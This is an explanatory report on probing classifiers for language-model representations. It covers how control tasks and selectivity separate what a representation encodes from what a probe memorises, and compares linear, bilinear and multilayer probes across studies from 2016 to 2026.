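# Selectivity and expressivity in linguistic probing classifiers

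## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

In natural language processing, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors inside a language model. Training the probe does not change the language model. When the probe predicts the property well on new text, researchers have usually taken this as a sign that the vectors carry information about the property. Many such studies appeared between about 2016 and 2019, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural representations.

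A probe's accuracy is ambiguous because the probe itself learns. A flexible enough probe can memorise which words go with which labels, and its accuracy then depends at least as much on its own training as on the vectors. The concepts of expressivity and selectivity help separate these two influences. A probe's expressivity is the range of mappings from inputs to labels that probes of its form can learn with a given training set-up. Selectivity, a measure from 2019, is the gap between accuracy on a real linguistic task and accuracy on a control task, in which every word has a random label.

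### Representations, word types and word tokens

A language model passes a sentence through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector (a list of numbers) for every word, building on the vectors of the layer below. This vector is called the word's representation at that layer.

A word type is a distinct word form, and a word token is one occurrence of it in text. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but, ignoring capitals, four types. Older word vectors, such as GloVe, were static, meaning that every token of a type had the same vector. Newer models produce contextual representations, which depend on the whole sentence, so "run" has different vectors in "a long run" and "they run daily".

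The founding experiments on probe design, from 2019 and 2020, used two models released in 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo consists of recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions and are trained to predict the next word in each direction. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each word's vector can draw on all the others at once, and it was trained mainly to fill in hidden words. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the probe scores from these experiments describe that generation of models.

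### How researchers train and score a probe

A researcher starts with labeled text. For English grammar, this is usually the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated news text with about 40,000 training sentences. The researcher runs each sentence through the language model, stores the vector of every token at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. Only the probe's weights change. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) brought the method to image networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model and stressed that the measurement must never influence the model.

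The simplest probe is linear. For a representation h, it computes softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row of weights for each label, b holds one constant per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, inserts one or more layers of non-linear units between h and the output. This lets it respond to combinations of features, whereas a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features for each label. A class of probes that share a form, such as linear probes or MLPs, is called a probe family.

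The score is accuracy on held-out text, which is the percentage of correct predictions for tokens not used in training. Holding out sentences protects against a probe that has memorised the training sentences, but much less against one that has memorised words, because most word types in the held-out text also occur in the training text.

This report uses two tasks as running examples. The first is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each token one of the Penn Treebank's 45 tags. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) gives the example "Soon she was running the office", whose tags are, in order, RB (adverb), PRP (personal pronoun), VBD (past-tense verb), VBG (the -ing form of a verb), DT (determiner) and NN (singular noun).

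The other task is dependency edge prediction. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root attaches to another word, its syntactic head. In the same sentence, "office" is the object of "running", so its head is word 4. "The" attaches to "office", so its head is word 6. "Soon", "she" and "was" all attach to "running", which is the root. The label is the head's position in the sentence, so the number of possible labels grows with the sentence's length. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the probe the word's vector and the vectors of the whole sentence to predict the word's head. They score each prediction separately, without requiring the predictions to form a tree, and exclude the root.

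### Two readings of a high score

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on the vectors of pretrained models to tag parts of speech in the Penn Treebank. The probes reached 97.26 per cent accuracy on the best layer of ELMo and 96.95 per cent on the best layer of the smaller BERT model. The best earlier tagger without pretrained representations had reached 97.96 per cent, so the linear probes came within about a point of a specialised system. Liu, Gardner and colleagues thought it reasonable to conclude that the vectors encode a property if a simple model can predict it from them.

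In the same experiment, the linear probe reached 90.49 per cent accuracy on GloVe vectors, which is a reason for caution about high scores. A word has the same GloVe vector in every sentence, so the probe must give every token of a word type the same tag. Word identity alone is therefore enough to tag about nine tokens in ten correctly, and the comparison between representations rests on the few percentage points above that.

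A score of 97 can arise in two ways. The vectors may group words by part of speech, with nouns in one region and adverbs in another, so that the probe only has to learn which tag goes with each group. Or the vectors may only distinguish one word from another, while the probe learns from its training labels that "office" is a noun and "soon" is an adverb. In the second case, the knowledge of grammar comes from the labels.

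Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's work, illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The model represents each word with one of two symbols, M or N, which cannot separate three classes. A probe that receives only the symbols will confuse R with S, showing that the model does not distinguish them. But if the representation also reveals the word's identity, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises, hiding the fact that the model does not distinguish the two classes.

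Real vectors probably offer both kinds of help at once, so this is a question of degree. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes in some meaningful sense. Accuracy alone establishes only that the property can be computed.

### Why an expressive probe can learn any task

Hewitt and Liang state the worry in general terms. If a representation preserves everything about the sentence (a lossless encoding), a probe that is expressive enough and has enough labelled examples can learn any task from it.

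Suppose a model turns each sentence x into vectors h = e(x), and different sentences always produce different vectors. Then an inverse function e⁻¹ can recover the sentence from its vectors. For any rule f that assigns labels to the words of a sentence, f(e⁻¹(h)) therefore produces the correct labels from the vectors alone. If the probe family is rich enough to contain this function, or something close to it, enough training data will let the probe find it.

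No step depends on what f is, so f could be part-of-speech tagging or a labelling made by rolling dice. At this limit, a probe can reach high accuracy on every task, so high accuracy gives no information about how the model has arranged its vectors. The Stanford post compares this to training a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which nobody takes to mean that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

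Actual probes fall short of the limit because they usually receive one or two vectors rather than the whole sentence the argument assumes, probe families have finite capacity, and annotated text is scarce. For part-of-speech tagging, though, memorisation requires much less than a lossless encoding. It is enough for the vector to preserve the word's identity, though some information about its neighbours helps. Some of the first evidence on how closely ordinary probes approach this kind of memorisation came from untrained networks.

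### Untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman compared training objectives by training recurrent encoders on language modelling, translation and two other tasks. They then froze the encoders and trained MLP probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict part-of-speech tags from the encoders' vectors. Their baseline was an untrained encoder with the same kind of architecture and random weights, which cannot have learned any grammar. They also varied the amount of annotated text used to train the probes, from all of it down to 1 per cent, or about 400 sentences.

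| Share of probe training data | Untrained encoder, first recurrent layer (%) | Best trained encoder (%) | Gap (points) | Most frequent tag for each word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 81.8 |

The last column gives the accuracy of a simple lookup that assigns each word the tag it most often had in the training text. With all the data, the random network beat this lookup by almost four points and came within 3.2 points of the best trained encoder, a bidirectional language model. With 1 per cent of the data it fell well below the lookup, while the trained encoder lost only about two points. (The random network's input vectors, which hold no context, did better than its first recurrent layer in that condition, at 79.5 per cent, but this too was below the lookup.)

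Zhang and Bowman attributed this result to memorisation. A random recurrent network still mixes each word with its neighbours in a consistent way, so its vectors preserve a scrambled record of the local text. A large probe trained on 40,000 sentences can learn which configurations of words go with which tags, but 400 sentences contain too few configurations for this to work. A representation that already places similar words close together loses far less accuracy with the smaller training set, because a few examples from each group are enough to label the rest.

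Results from the bottom layer support this account. At that layer, before any context enters, the untrained network gives each word a random vector that can only identify the word. Probes trained on these vectors with all the data scored about 90.2 per cent, roughly the same as the lookup and close to the 90.6 per cent that the best trained word vectors reached at the same layer. The probe must have supplied all the linguistic information behind the random vectors' score.

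Zhang and Bowman then tested the explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a given vector, choosing from about 1,000 mid-frequency words. The probes did worse on every trained encoder than on the untrained ones. This is good evidence that the trained encoders' advantage in tagging comes from something other than easier access to the surrounding words. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, found a similar pattern in vectors for whole sentences. Probes on one untrained encoder reached 89.2 per cent accuracy on the tense of the main verb, against 90.5 for the best version trained on translation. They were also far better at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, with 88.8 per cent accuracy against 58.3. However, these encoders were not wholly untrained, because they received pretrained word vectors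 as input.

An untrained baseline compares two representations under the same probe. If the probe is more accurate on the trained encoder, training has added something useful for the task. The comparison does not show how much of the trained encoder's 97.0 per cent the probe could have achieved by memorising words. The Stanford post makes the same objection, that a random representation does not directly measure what the probe family can do by itself.

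### Early arguments for simple and for complex probes

One way to reduce the danger of memorisation is to keep the probe simple. Alain and Bengio used linear probes for a different reason. They wanted to explain why probes on deeper layers do better, even though each layer computes its output from the one before it and so cannot contain more information about the input. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed. They argued that a network rearranges information into a form that is easier to use. To illustrate this, they showed a photograph of a lion next to a raw printout of an image file's bytes; only the photograph would warn a person in time to run. On this view, a linear probe is suitable because it measures how easy the information is to use, and a stronger probe would obscure these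 differences between layers. Alain and Bengio also knew that large networks can fit random labels, and warned that a probe which overfitted in this way would give meaningless measurements.

Liu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language. They chose linear probes because the probes' limited capacity let them focus on information that is easy to extract.

Conversely, a property may be present in a form that no linear function can read. If a linear probe failed on such a property, the researcher would wrongly report that it was absent. Conneau and colleagues built training sets of 100,000 sentences per task so that they could train multilayer probes with many parameters, in case the encoders stored the relevant properties non-linearly. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that when their own probes failed, the vector might lack the information or the probe might lack the capacity to extract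 it. Hewitt and Liang note that in earlier work, MLPs tended to show much the same trends as simpler probes.

Experiments with larger probes did not settle the matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced the linear probe on ELMo with an MLP of 1,024 hidden units, the score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29.37 to 47.45, and the score for predicting the phrase label three levels above a word in the syntax tree rose from 67.50 to 78.80. Advocates of complex probes can attribute these gains to information that the linear probe missed, while sceptics can attribute them to the MLP's greater capacity to learn the task itself.

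## Building a control task and computing selectivity

Knowing how well a probe could score by memorising words alone would help settle the dispute over larger probes. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with a control task. They train a second probe on the same text and vectors, but replace the real labels with one randomly drawn label for each word type. The language model cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can beat guessing only by memorising which label goes with which word.

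Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points:

selectivity = linguistic accuracy − control accuracy

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports a linear probe that scored 97.2 per cent on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which gives a selectivity of 26.0.

### Constructing the control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is as follows.

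1. List every word type v in the corpus, including types that occur only in the held-out text.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, independently of all the others. Hewitt and Liang call this tag C(v), the control behaviour of v.
3. Give every token the tag of its type. A sentence with the words x₁, x₂, …, x_T then has the labels C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T), whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same family on these labels, with the same vectors, training sentences and settings as the probe for the linguistic task.
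5. Measure the accuracy of both probes on the same held-out sentences and subtract.

The control labels come from the linguistic task's label set, here the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank. Both probes therefore have the same inputs, possible outputs, and number of weights.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have "structure", meaning that a token's label depends only on its word type, and "randomness", meaning that each type's label is drawn independently at random. Stanford NLP explains that randomness ensures no representation can have learned the task in advance, while structure makes it possible for the probe to learn it. If a researcher kept the structure but labelled each word by its length, the score would again mix what the vectors encode with what the probe memorised, because a language model might well represent word length. Without structure, the same word would have a new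 label each time it occurred, and the probe would have nothing to memorise.

To solve the control task, a probe has to recover the word's identity from its vector and then produce the label assigned to it. The probe must learn the label of each word type separately, because the label of "office" does not help predict the label of "factory", however similar their vectors are. Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, and the same probe will score lower on vectors that make words harder to tell apart, so a selectivity figure always applies to a probe family with particular settings on a particular representation.

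In step 2, Hewitt and Liang draw tags in proportion to their frequency in the real text. If all 45 tags were equally likely, each would cover only about 2 per cent of word types. Even a probe that always guessed the most common label would then score much higher on the real task than on the control, which would inflate its selectivity. Matching the frequencies mostly prevents this. The match is approximate because a single draw fixes the label of every "the" in the corpus, but Hewitt and Liang do not consider the exact distribution crucial.

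### A control for dependency edges

In dependency edge prediction, a fixed random position would not work as a control behaviour, because a word whose label was "9" would have no valid label in a sentence of six words. Hewitt and Liang instead draw one of three behaviours for each word type, with equal probability:

- attach to self: the label is the token's own position
- attach to first: the label is 1
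- attach to last: the label is the position of the sentence's last word

In the earlier example, "Soon she was running the office", suppose the rule drawn at random is attach to last for "soon", attach to first for "she" and "the", and attach to self for "was" and "office". Without the root, "running", the control labels are 6 for "soon", 1 for "she", 3 for "was", 1 for "the" and 6 for "office". The real heads, in the same order, are 4, 4, 4, 6 and 4. In a nine-word sentence, the control label for "soon" would be 9.

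Unlike a real dependency analysis, the control labels can attach a word to itself and do not form a tree. The two tasks can still be compared because Hewitt and Liang score each word's prediction separately in both. However, chance accuracy is higher than in the tagging control, since a probe that applied one behaviour to every word would be right about a third of the time.

### A worked example

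The following corpus is small enough to work through by hand and has three tags, D for determiners, N for nouns and V for verbs. The training sentences contain six nouns, four verbs and two determiners, so a six-sided die can reproduce the proportions, with 1 to 3 giving N, 4 and 5 giving V, and 6 giving D. Suppose one roll for each word type gives N to "the", "love" and "fades", V to "dogs" and "bark", and D to "cats" and "birds".

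| Part of the corpus | Sentence | Part-of-speech tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the dogs bark | D N V | N V V |
| Training | cats love the dogs | N V D N | D N N V |
| Training | love fades | N V | N N |
| Training | dogs love cats | N V N | V N D |
| Held-out | the dogs love birds | D N V N | N V N D |
| Held-out | the love fades | D N V | N N N |
| Held-out | cats love dogs | N V N | D N V |

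A probe that only memorises gives each word the label it had most often in training, and predicts N, the most common label overall, for words it has never seen. On the real tags, it labels nine of the ten held-out tokens correctly. It mislabels "love" as a verb in "the love fades", while its prediction for the unseen word "birds" happens to be correct. On the control labels, it also gets nine right, missing only "birds", so its selectivity is 90 − 90 = 0.

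If the vectors reveal only each token's part of speech, a probe can tag all ten held-out tokens correctly. On the control task, however, it must give every noun the same label because it cannot distinguish one noun from another. The best rule it can learn from the training sentences is N for determiners, V for nouns and N for verbs. This rule fails on "birds", "cats" and the noun "love", so the control accuracy is 70 per cent and the selectivity is 30 percentage points. With a realistic vocabulary of thousands of nouns, a single label would fit a much smaller share of them, and selectivity would be much higher.

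### The score of a pure memoriser

A probe that memorises its training data perfectly still scores below 100 per cent on a control task, because some held-out words never occur in the training text. A probe's highest expected score depends on u, the share of held-out tokens whose word type is missing from the training text, and m, the share of tokens that carry the most common control label.

A perfect memoriser is right on every token of a known type, which contributes 1 − u to its accuracy. For an unknown type, the label is a fresh random draw, so no predictor can do better on average than to guess the commonest label. The guess is right with probability m and contributes u × m. The total is

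(1 − u) + um = 1 − u(1 − m)

This is 1 minus the product of the fraction of tokens that are unseen and the error rate from always guessing the most frequent tag. If 5 per cent of held-out tokens are unseen and the most frequent tag covers 13 per cent of tokens, the memoriser scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.87 = 0.9565, or 95.65 per cent. If the 45 tags were equally likely, m would be 1/45 and the score would be 95.11 per cent. The ceiling therefore depends mostly on the fraction of held-out tokens that are unseen, and barely on how the researcher draws the labels.

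The ceiling is worth computing before training any probe because it limits how low selectivity can fall. With a ceiling of 95.65 per cent, a probe that tags 97 per cent of tokens correctly has an expected selectivity of at least 1.35, even if it has memorised the control label of every word in the training text. Scoring close to the ceiling also takes less memorisation than it might seem, because a small number of very common words make up much of any English text. A probe that has learned only those words' labels will already do well on the control task.

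### Negative selectivity

Selectivity is negative when a probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This happened several times in Hewitt and Liang's dependency experiments. The lowest selectivity, −9.0, came from an MLP on the vectors of an untrained recurrent network. The MLP predicted 86.5 per cent of the real heads correctly, so its control accuracy was 95.5 per cent. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words through a weighted product of their two vectors, had a selectivity of −4.3 on the same vectors. An MLP on the first layer of the trained ELMo model had a selectivity of −0.7.

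These results are possible because the control task is in one respect easier than the linguistic task. A probe must relate "office" to the rest of the sentence to find its real head, but to find its control label it only has to recognise the word and apply a fixed rule about the word's own position or the ends of the sentence. An untrained network preserves word identity well and has learned no syntax, so one would expect it to have negative selectivity.

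Part-of-speech tagging can produce negative values in the same way, because some words take more than one real tag but every word has a single control label. Zhang and Bowman's lookup of each word's most frequent tag scored 89.9 per cent on real tags. If the same lookup scored 95.65 per cent on the control, as in the calculation above, its selectivity would be about −6. A probe that relies entirely on memorised words therefore need not have a selectivity of zero. A negative value shows that the probe can use word identity more successfully than it can use what the vectors offer for the linguistic task, but the vectors may still contain useful linguistic information.

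### Objections to structure and randomness

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticised this design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They agreed that probing needs controlled baselines, but objected to combining structure and randomness.

One objection to control tasks is that their structure removes ambiguity. In English, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a good tagger has to use context. In a control task, "love" has the same label everywhere. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a fairly trivial task that does not look like natural language.

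They also point out that a method with no learned parameters solves the control task optimally. It looks up the label that each word had in the training text and gives unseen words the most frequent label. This is the pure memoriser from above, and the formula for its accuracy comes from their critique. If a plain lookup is the best possible solution, they argue, the control rewards memorisation and nothing else. (Whether a good probe should be bad at memorising is a separate question, which they also raise.)

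Hewitt and Liang introduced selectivity to put linguistic accuracy in the context of a probe's capacity to memorise from word types, which answers much of this objection. A task that measures memorisation should be solvable by memorisation, and it need not resemble language. The comparison with a lookup also omits part of what the probe has to do. The lookup receives the word itself and stores one entry for every type in the training text, whereas a probe receives a vector. The probe has to learn to use these vectors to distinguish thousands of words, and fit all their labels into a limited number of weights. Some probe families do this far better than others, and the control task measures this difference.

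The loss of ambiguity also matters less for part-of-speech tagging than the example of "love" suggests, according to Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements. For English, they estimated that the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits before a probe is given a vector for the word, 0.39 bits with a static vector from fastText, and 0.23 bits with a contextual vector from BERT. Word identity alone removed almost nine tenths of the uncertainty, so labels that depend only on the word type are a reasonable stand-in for a task of this kind.

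The objection is stronger for memorisation that involves context. A probe could learn from its training labels that "love" after "the" is a noun, even if the vectors encode nothing about part of speech. Untrained networks beat the word-by-word lookup in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, which suggests that probes do learn from local combinations of words. A control task with one label per word type cannot detect this, because context never changes the label. High selectivity therefore shows only that a probe memorises individual words poorly. Pimentel and colleagues propose a comparison that keeps the real, ambiguous labels and instead removes the context from the vectors.

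Their criticism is also a reason not to read selectivity as the share of a score that comes from the representation. The linguistic and control tasks differ in difficulty, so subtracting control accuracy from linguistic accuracy does not separate what the probe memorised from what the representation encodes. Selectivity is more informative for comparing probes on the same linguistic task with the same control labels.

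### Random labels for examples instead of types

A common mistake is to draw a random label for each example instead of each word type. In the toy corpus, this would mean rolling the die again for every token, so "dogs" might be V in one sentence and D in the next, and the labels would no longer have any structure.

When each example's label is drawn independently at random, no probe can beat chance on held-out data, because a held-out label is unrelated to its vector and to everything in the training set. If the labels have probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and a probe predicts label k for a share q_k of the examples, its expected accuracy is p₁q₁ + … + p_Kq_K, which can't exceed the largest p_k. When the K labels are equally likely, expected accuracy is exactly 1/K for every probe, whether it is linear or an MLP with millions of weights.

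"Selectivity" then becomes accuracy minus chance. If there are four equally likely labels, and a linear probe scores 70 per cent on the real task and an MLP 80 per cent, their selectivities will be close to 45 and 55 points, even if the MLP's whole advantage comes from memorisation. The measure ranks probes exactly as accuracy does, so it cannot detect excess expressivity.

When each example is given its own random label, high accuracy on the training data shows that a probe has the capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang contrast their design with experiments that Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers published in 2017, which showed that neural networks can fit completely random labels. Accuracy on held-out data can reveal this capacity only if something that the probe can memorise recurs there.

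The toolkit Probe-Ably, presented in *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021), made this mistake by default. It trains probes of varying complexity and reports their selectivity. If users did not supply their own control labels, it assigned random labels to individual examples. The paper advises users to distrust a probe if its selectivity starts to fall as its complexity rises, because the probe is then expressive enough to fit the control task. This advice is sound when control labels are attached to types. With the default labels, held-out control accuracy stays at chance however complex the probe is, so selectivity cannot fall for this reason. The paper's own demonstration on part-of-speech tagging avoided the problem by using Hewitt and Liang's control.

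Researchers can run the lookup on the control labels to test for this mistake without training a probe. If the labels are attached to word types, the lookup will score close to 1 − u(1 − m), so a score at chance means they are not.

### Two controls from 2026

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied vision-language models that produce a series of internal vectors between viewing an image and answering a question about it. They trained linear probes to predict the letter of the answer, A to D, on 191 multiple-choice questions. The probes read either the state from which the model produces its answer or an internal vector that the model feeds back into itself. For the control, which they attribute to Hewitt and Liang, they gave each question a random letter and repeated the training with five-fold cross-validation, so every question was held out once.

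This control works at the level of examples. Each question has its own random letter, so any probe has an expected accuracy of 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report selectivity above 25 points at the answer state for all five versions of their model, and conclude that the result is not an artefact of the probe family. The control cannot support that conclusion, because a far more expressive probe would also have scored about 25 per cent on the random letters.

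The uniform draw causes another problem because the real answers are uneven, with 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds. A probe that always answered A would score 37 per cent on the real labels and appear to have a selectivity of 12 points without having learned anything from the vectors. The main finding still holds against this 37 per cent baseline, since the probes on the answer state scored between 48.7 and 69.1 per cent. On the vectors that the model feeds back, four of the five versions scored below 37 per cent, and one reached 41.9. That figure is hard to reconcile with the report that selectivity there was always under 10 points, because the control accuracy would have to be above 31.9 per cent, about two standard errors higher than chance for a sample of this size.

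The random letters can still be used to check the procedure. A control score far above 25 per cent would suggest a fault, such as copies of the same question in both the training and the held-out data. Repeating the random draw would also show how much accuracy varies by chance with only 191 questions.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used a more informative control in experiments on small sequence models. The models learned to track a running state, such as whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far, or how many brackets are open. The probes read this state at every position. For the control, Jiang kept each sequence's series of labels intact but shuffled the series among the sequences, with ten different shuffles across three training runs of the models.

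This shuffle also leaves no recurring type for a probe to memorise, so it does not measure expressivity. But it preserves how often each label occurs at each position, so the control score shows what a probe could achieve from position alone. For bracket depth this was about 24 per cent, well above the 9 per cent expected from guessing evenly among the eleven possible depths. The control probes stayed at this level in every layer, which is good evidence that no information leaked from the training sequences into the held-out ones. The probes trained on the real labels scored 100 per cent. Subtracting the control score from this gives the accuracy beyond what position alone allows, which is useful but differs from selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

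Jiang would have learned very little from their original control, because his strings of zeros and ones contain only two types, and almost any probe could memorise two labels. A type-level control is informative only when the data contain many distinct units that recur in both the training and the held-out text, as words do.

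## Choosing between linear, bilinear and multilayer probes

A control task lets researchers compare probe families by how readily they memorise words as well as by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang made this comparison on ELMo in 2019. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe matched the accuracy of the multilayer ones and memorised far less. The choice is harder for dependency edges, where the most accurate probes were also the least selective.

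### What each family can compute

A tagging probe receives one vector h. Hewitt and Liang compared three forms:

- linear: softmax(Ah + b)
- MLP-1: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))
- MLP-2: softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h)))

The probe learns the weight matrices A, W₁, W₂ and W₃. The function g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLPs also have constants like b, which the formulas leave out.

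A linear probe adds up weighted features, so one feature's effect on a label's score cannot depend on another feature. Suppose two features x and y are each 0 or 1, and a word is a noun when they are equal and a verb when they differ. No linear probe can learn this rule, because any weights that score "verb" above "noun" for both (0, 1) and (1, 0) must also do so for (0, 0) or (1, 1). An MLP with one hidden layer (MLP-1) needs only two hidden units, since g(x − y) + g(y − x), where g is the ReLU function, is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they are equal.

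A second hidden layer lets the probe combine the features computed by the first. In principle this adds no expressive power, because a single hidden layer with enough units can already approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, though the number of units may have to be enormous. Pimentel and colleagues cite this approximation result to argue that counting a probe's layers is a poor way to measure how easily it can extract a property.

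For dependency edges, the probe scores every position j in the sentence as a possible head of word i, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores are:

- bilinear: hⱼᵀAhᵢ + b
- MLP-1: W₂ g(W₁[hⱼ; hᵢ])
- MLP-2: W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁[hⱼ; hᵢ]))

Here [hⱼ; hᵢ] denotes the two vectors joined end to end. A linear probe on this joined vector would be useless because its score would have the form u·hⱼ + v·hᵢ. The second term is the same for every candidate head, so the probe would choose the same head for every word in the sentence.

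The bilinear probe avoids this by multiplying features of one word with features of the other. For instance, a large weight on the product of "candidate is a noun" and "word is a determiner" favours nouns as heads of determiners. But for a given word i, the score is still linear in the candidate's vector, so the effect of one candidate feature cannot depend on another, as it can in an MLP.

The families also differ in size. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million. The bilinear probe has a simple form but still has about 1.05 million weights.

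### Results on ELMo at default settings

Hewitt and Liang trained these probes on the first layer of ELMo, using all 39,832 training sentences, 1,000 hidden units and no dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training). They scored the probes on the treebank's development set.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
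| Part-of-speech tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe's default selectivity as 16.7, but its table shows that this figure comes from training with dropout.)

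In tagging, replacing the linear probe with an MLP-1 raises linguistic accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6. The gain of 0.1 is too small to mean much, given that the accuracy of the default bilinear dependency probe differs by 0.7 points between the two times Hewitt and Liang report it. A researcher who chooses the linear probe therefore loses no meaningful accuracy and gets a score that is easier to interpret, because the linear probe is much worse at memorising words. It still gets 71.2 per cent of the random labels right, so memorisation remains a concern.

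For dependency edges, MLP-1 finds 3.3 percentage points more of the heads than the bilinear probe, and MLP-2 finds 4.9 points more. Hewitt and Liang infer that some information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear function, and suggest that a researcher might then prefer an MLP and tune it for selectivity. But the MLPs' control accuracy is also about ten points higher, so they could be finding the extra heads because they have more capacity to learn the task.

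The comparison between the two MLPs supports Hewitt and Liang's interpretation. MLP-2 finds 1.6 points more of the real heads than MLP-1 but scores a point lower on the control, so its advantage probably does not come from memorising single words better. MLP-2 is also the only MLP that still outperforms the bilinear probe after all three are tuned for selectivity.

The linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 cannot be compared with the bilinear probe's 6.6, because chance accuracy is higher on the dependency control task. For the same reason, no general selectivity threshold determines whether a probe is selective.

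### The dispute over tagging errors

Two probes with almost the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on part-of-speech tagging with default settings and examined which tags each kind confused.

The MLPs' largest advantage was in telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun. In "rental equipment", for example, the MLPs correctly labeled "rental" as an adjective, following the treebank, while the linear probes labeled it as a noun. The distinction is subtle because English also forms compounds from two nouns.

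The linear probes were substantially better at recognising singular proper nouns than the MLPs, which often mislabelled them as plural when they ended in -s, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." and "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest that an MLP is expressive enough to detect signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately, and then combine them into a tag. If so, the MLP has learned a distinction that is not ELMo's, and this less selective probe reflects ELMo's representations less faithfully than the linear one.

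Pimentel and colleagues conclude the opposite, that researchers should use the best probe available. They expect a researcher to misread the representation more often with a simpler, more selective probe, because more complex probes are more accurate overall. They accept that a linear probe can show that information is more accessible, but its failure to find information does not show that the information is absent.

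Neither argument is conclusive. Pimentel and colleagues rely on the MLP's higher accuracy, but in tagging the difference is one token in a thousand. Accuracy also measures agreement with the treebank's annotators, not faithfulness to ELMo. If ELMo represents "Systems" as a plural, the MLP's error is more faithful to ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is also incomplete, because a linear probe can combine a proper-noun feature with a final -s by giving both a positive weight in the score for plural proper nouns. Greater expressivity would explain the difference only if ELMo encodes one of these features in a way that a linear probe cannot read. Confusion counts cannot show whether it does, so settling the question would require independent evidence of how ELMo represents such names.

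### Linear and multilayer probes on newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the comparison to 25 models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most are decoder-only transformers, the usual design for current language models. The set includes GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, some of them in instruction-tuned versions. The paper appeared at ACL in July 2026, but its newest models date from 2024.

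The probes had two tasks. In the inflection task, they predicted a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with eight possible categories in English. In the lexeme task, they predicted its base form, so "walk" and "walked" share a label. The texts came from annotated corpora in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. When a model split a word into several pieces, Li and Subramani used the vector of the last piece. For the control, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

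Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Their MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units. On English inflection, the linear probe was about 90 to 98 per cent accurate at every depth they tabulate. The table below gives selectivity for four of the models, with the linear probe before the slash and the MLP after.

| English inflection: selectivity (points) | Lowest layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Top layer |
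|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 34.8 / 13.9 | 48.6 / 30.7 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 59.6 / 50.5 | 60.9 / 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 / 5.0 | 51.6 / 45.4 | 48.2 / 41.4 | 47.4 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9 / 5.1 | 38.3 / 28.2 | 53.8 / 45.6 | 53.3 / 45.7 | 52.3 / 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.9 / 24.8 | 48.3 / 58.8 | 58.9 / 64.7 | 56.6 / 62.5 | 54.8 / 59.5 |

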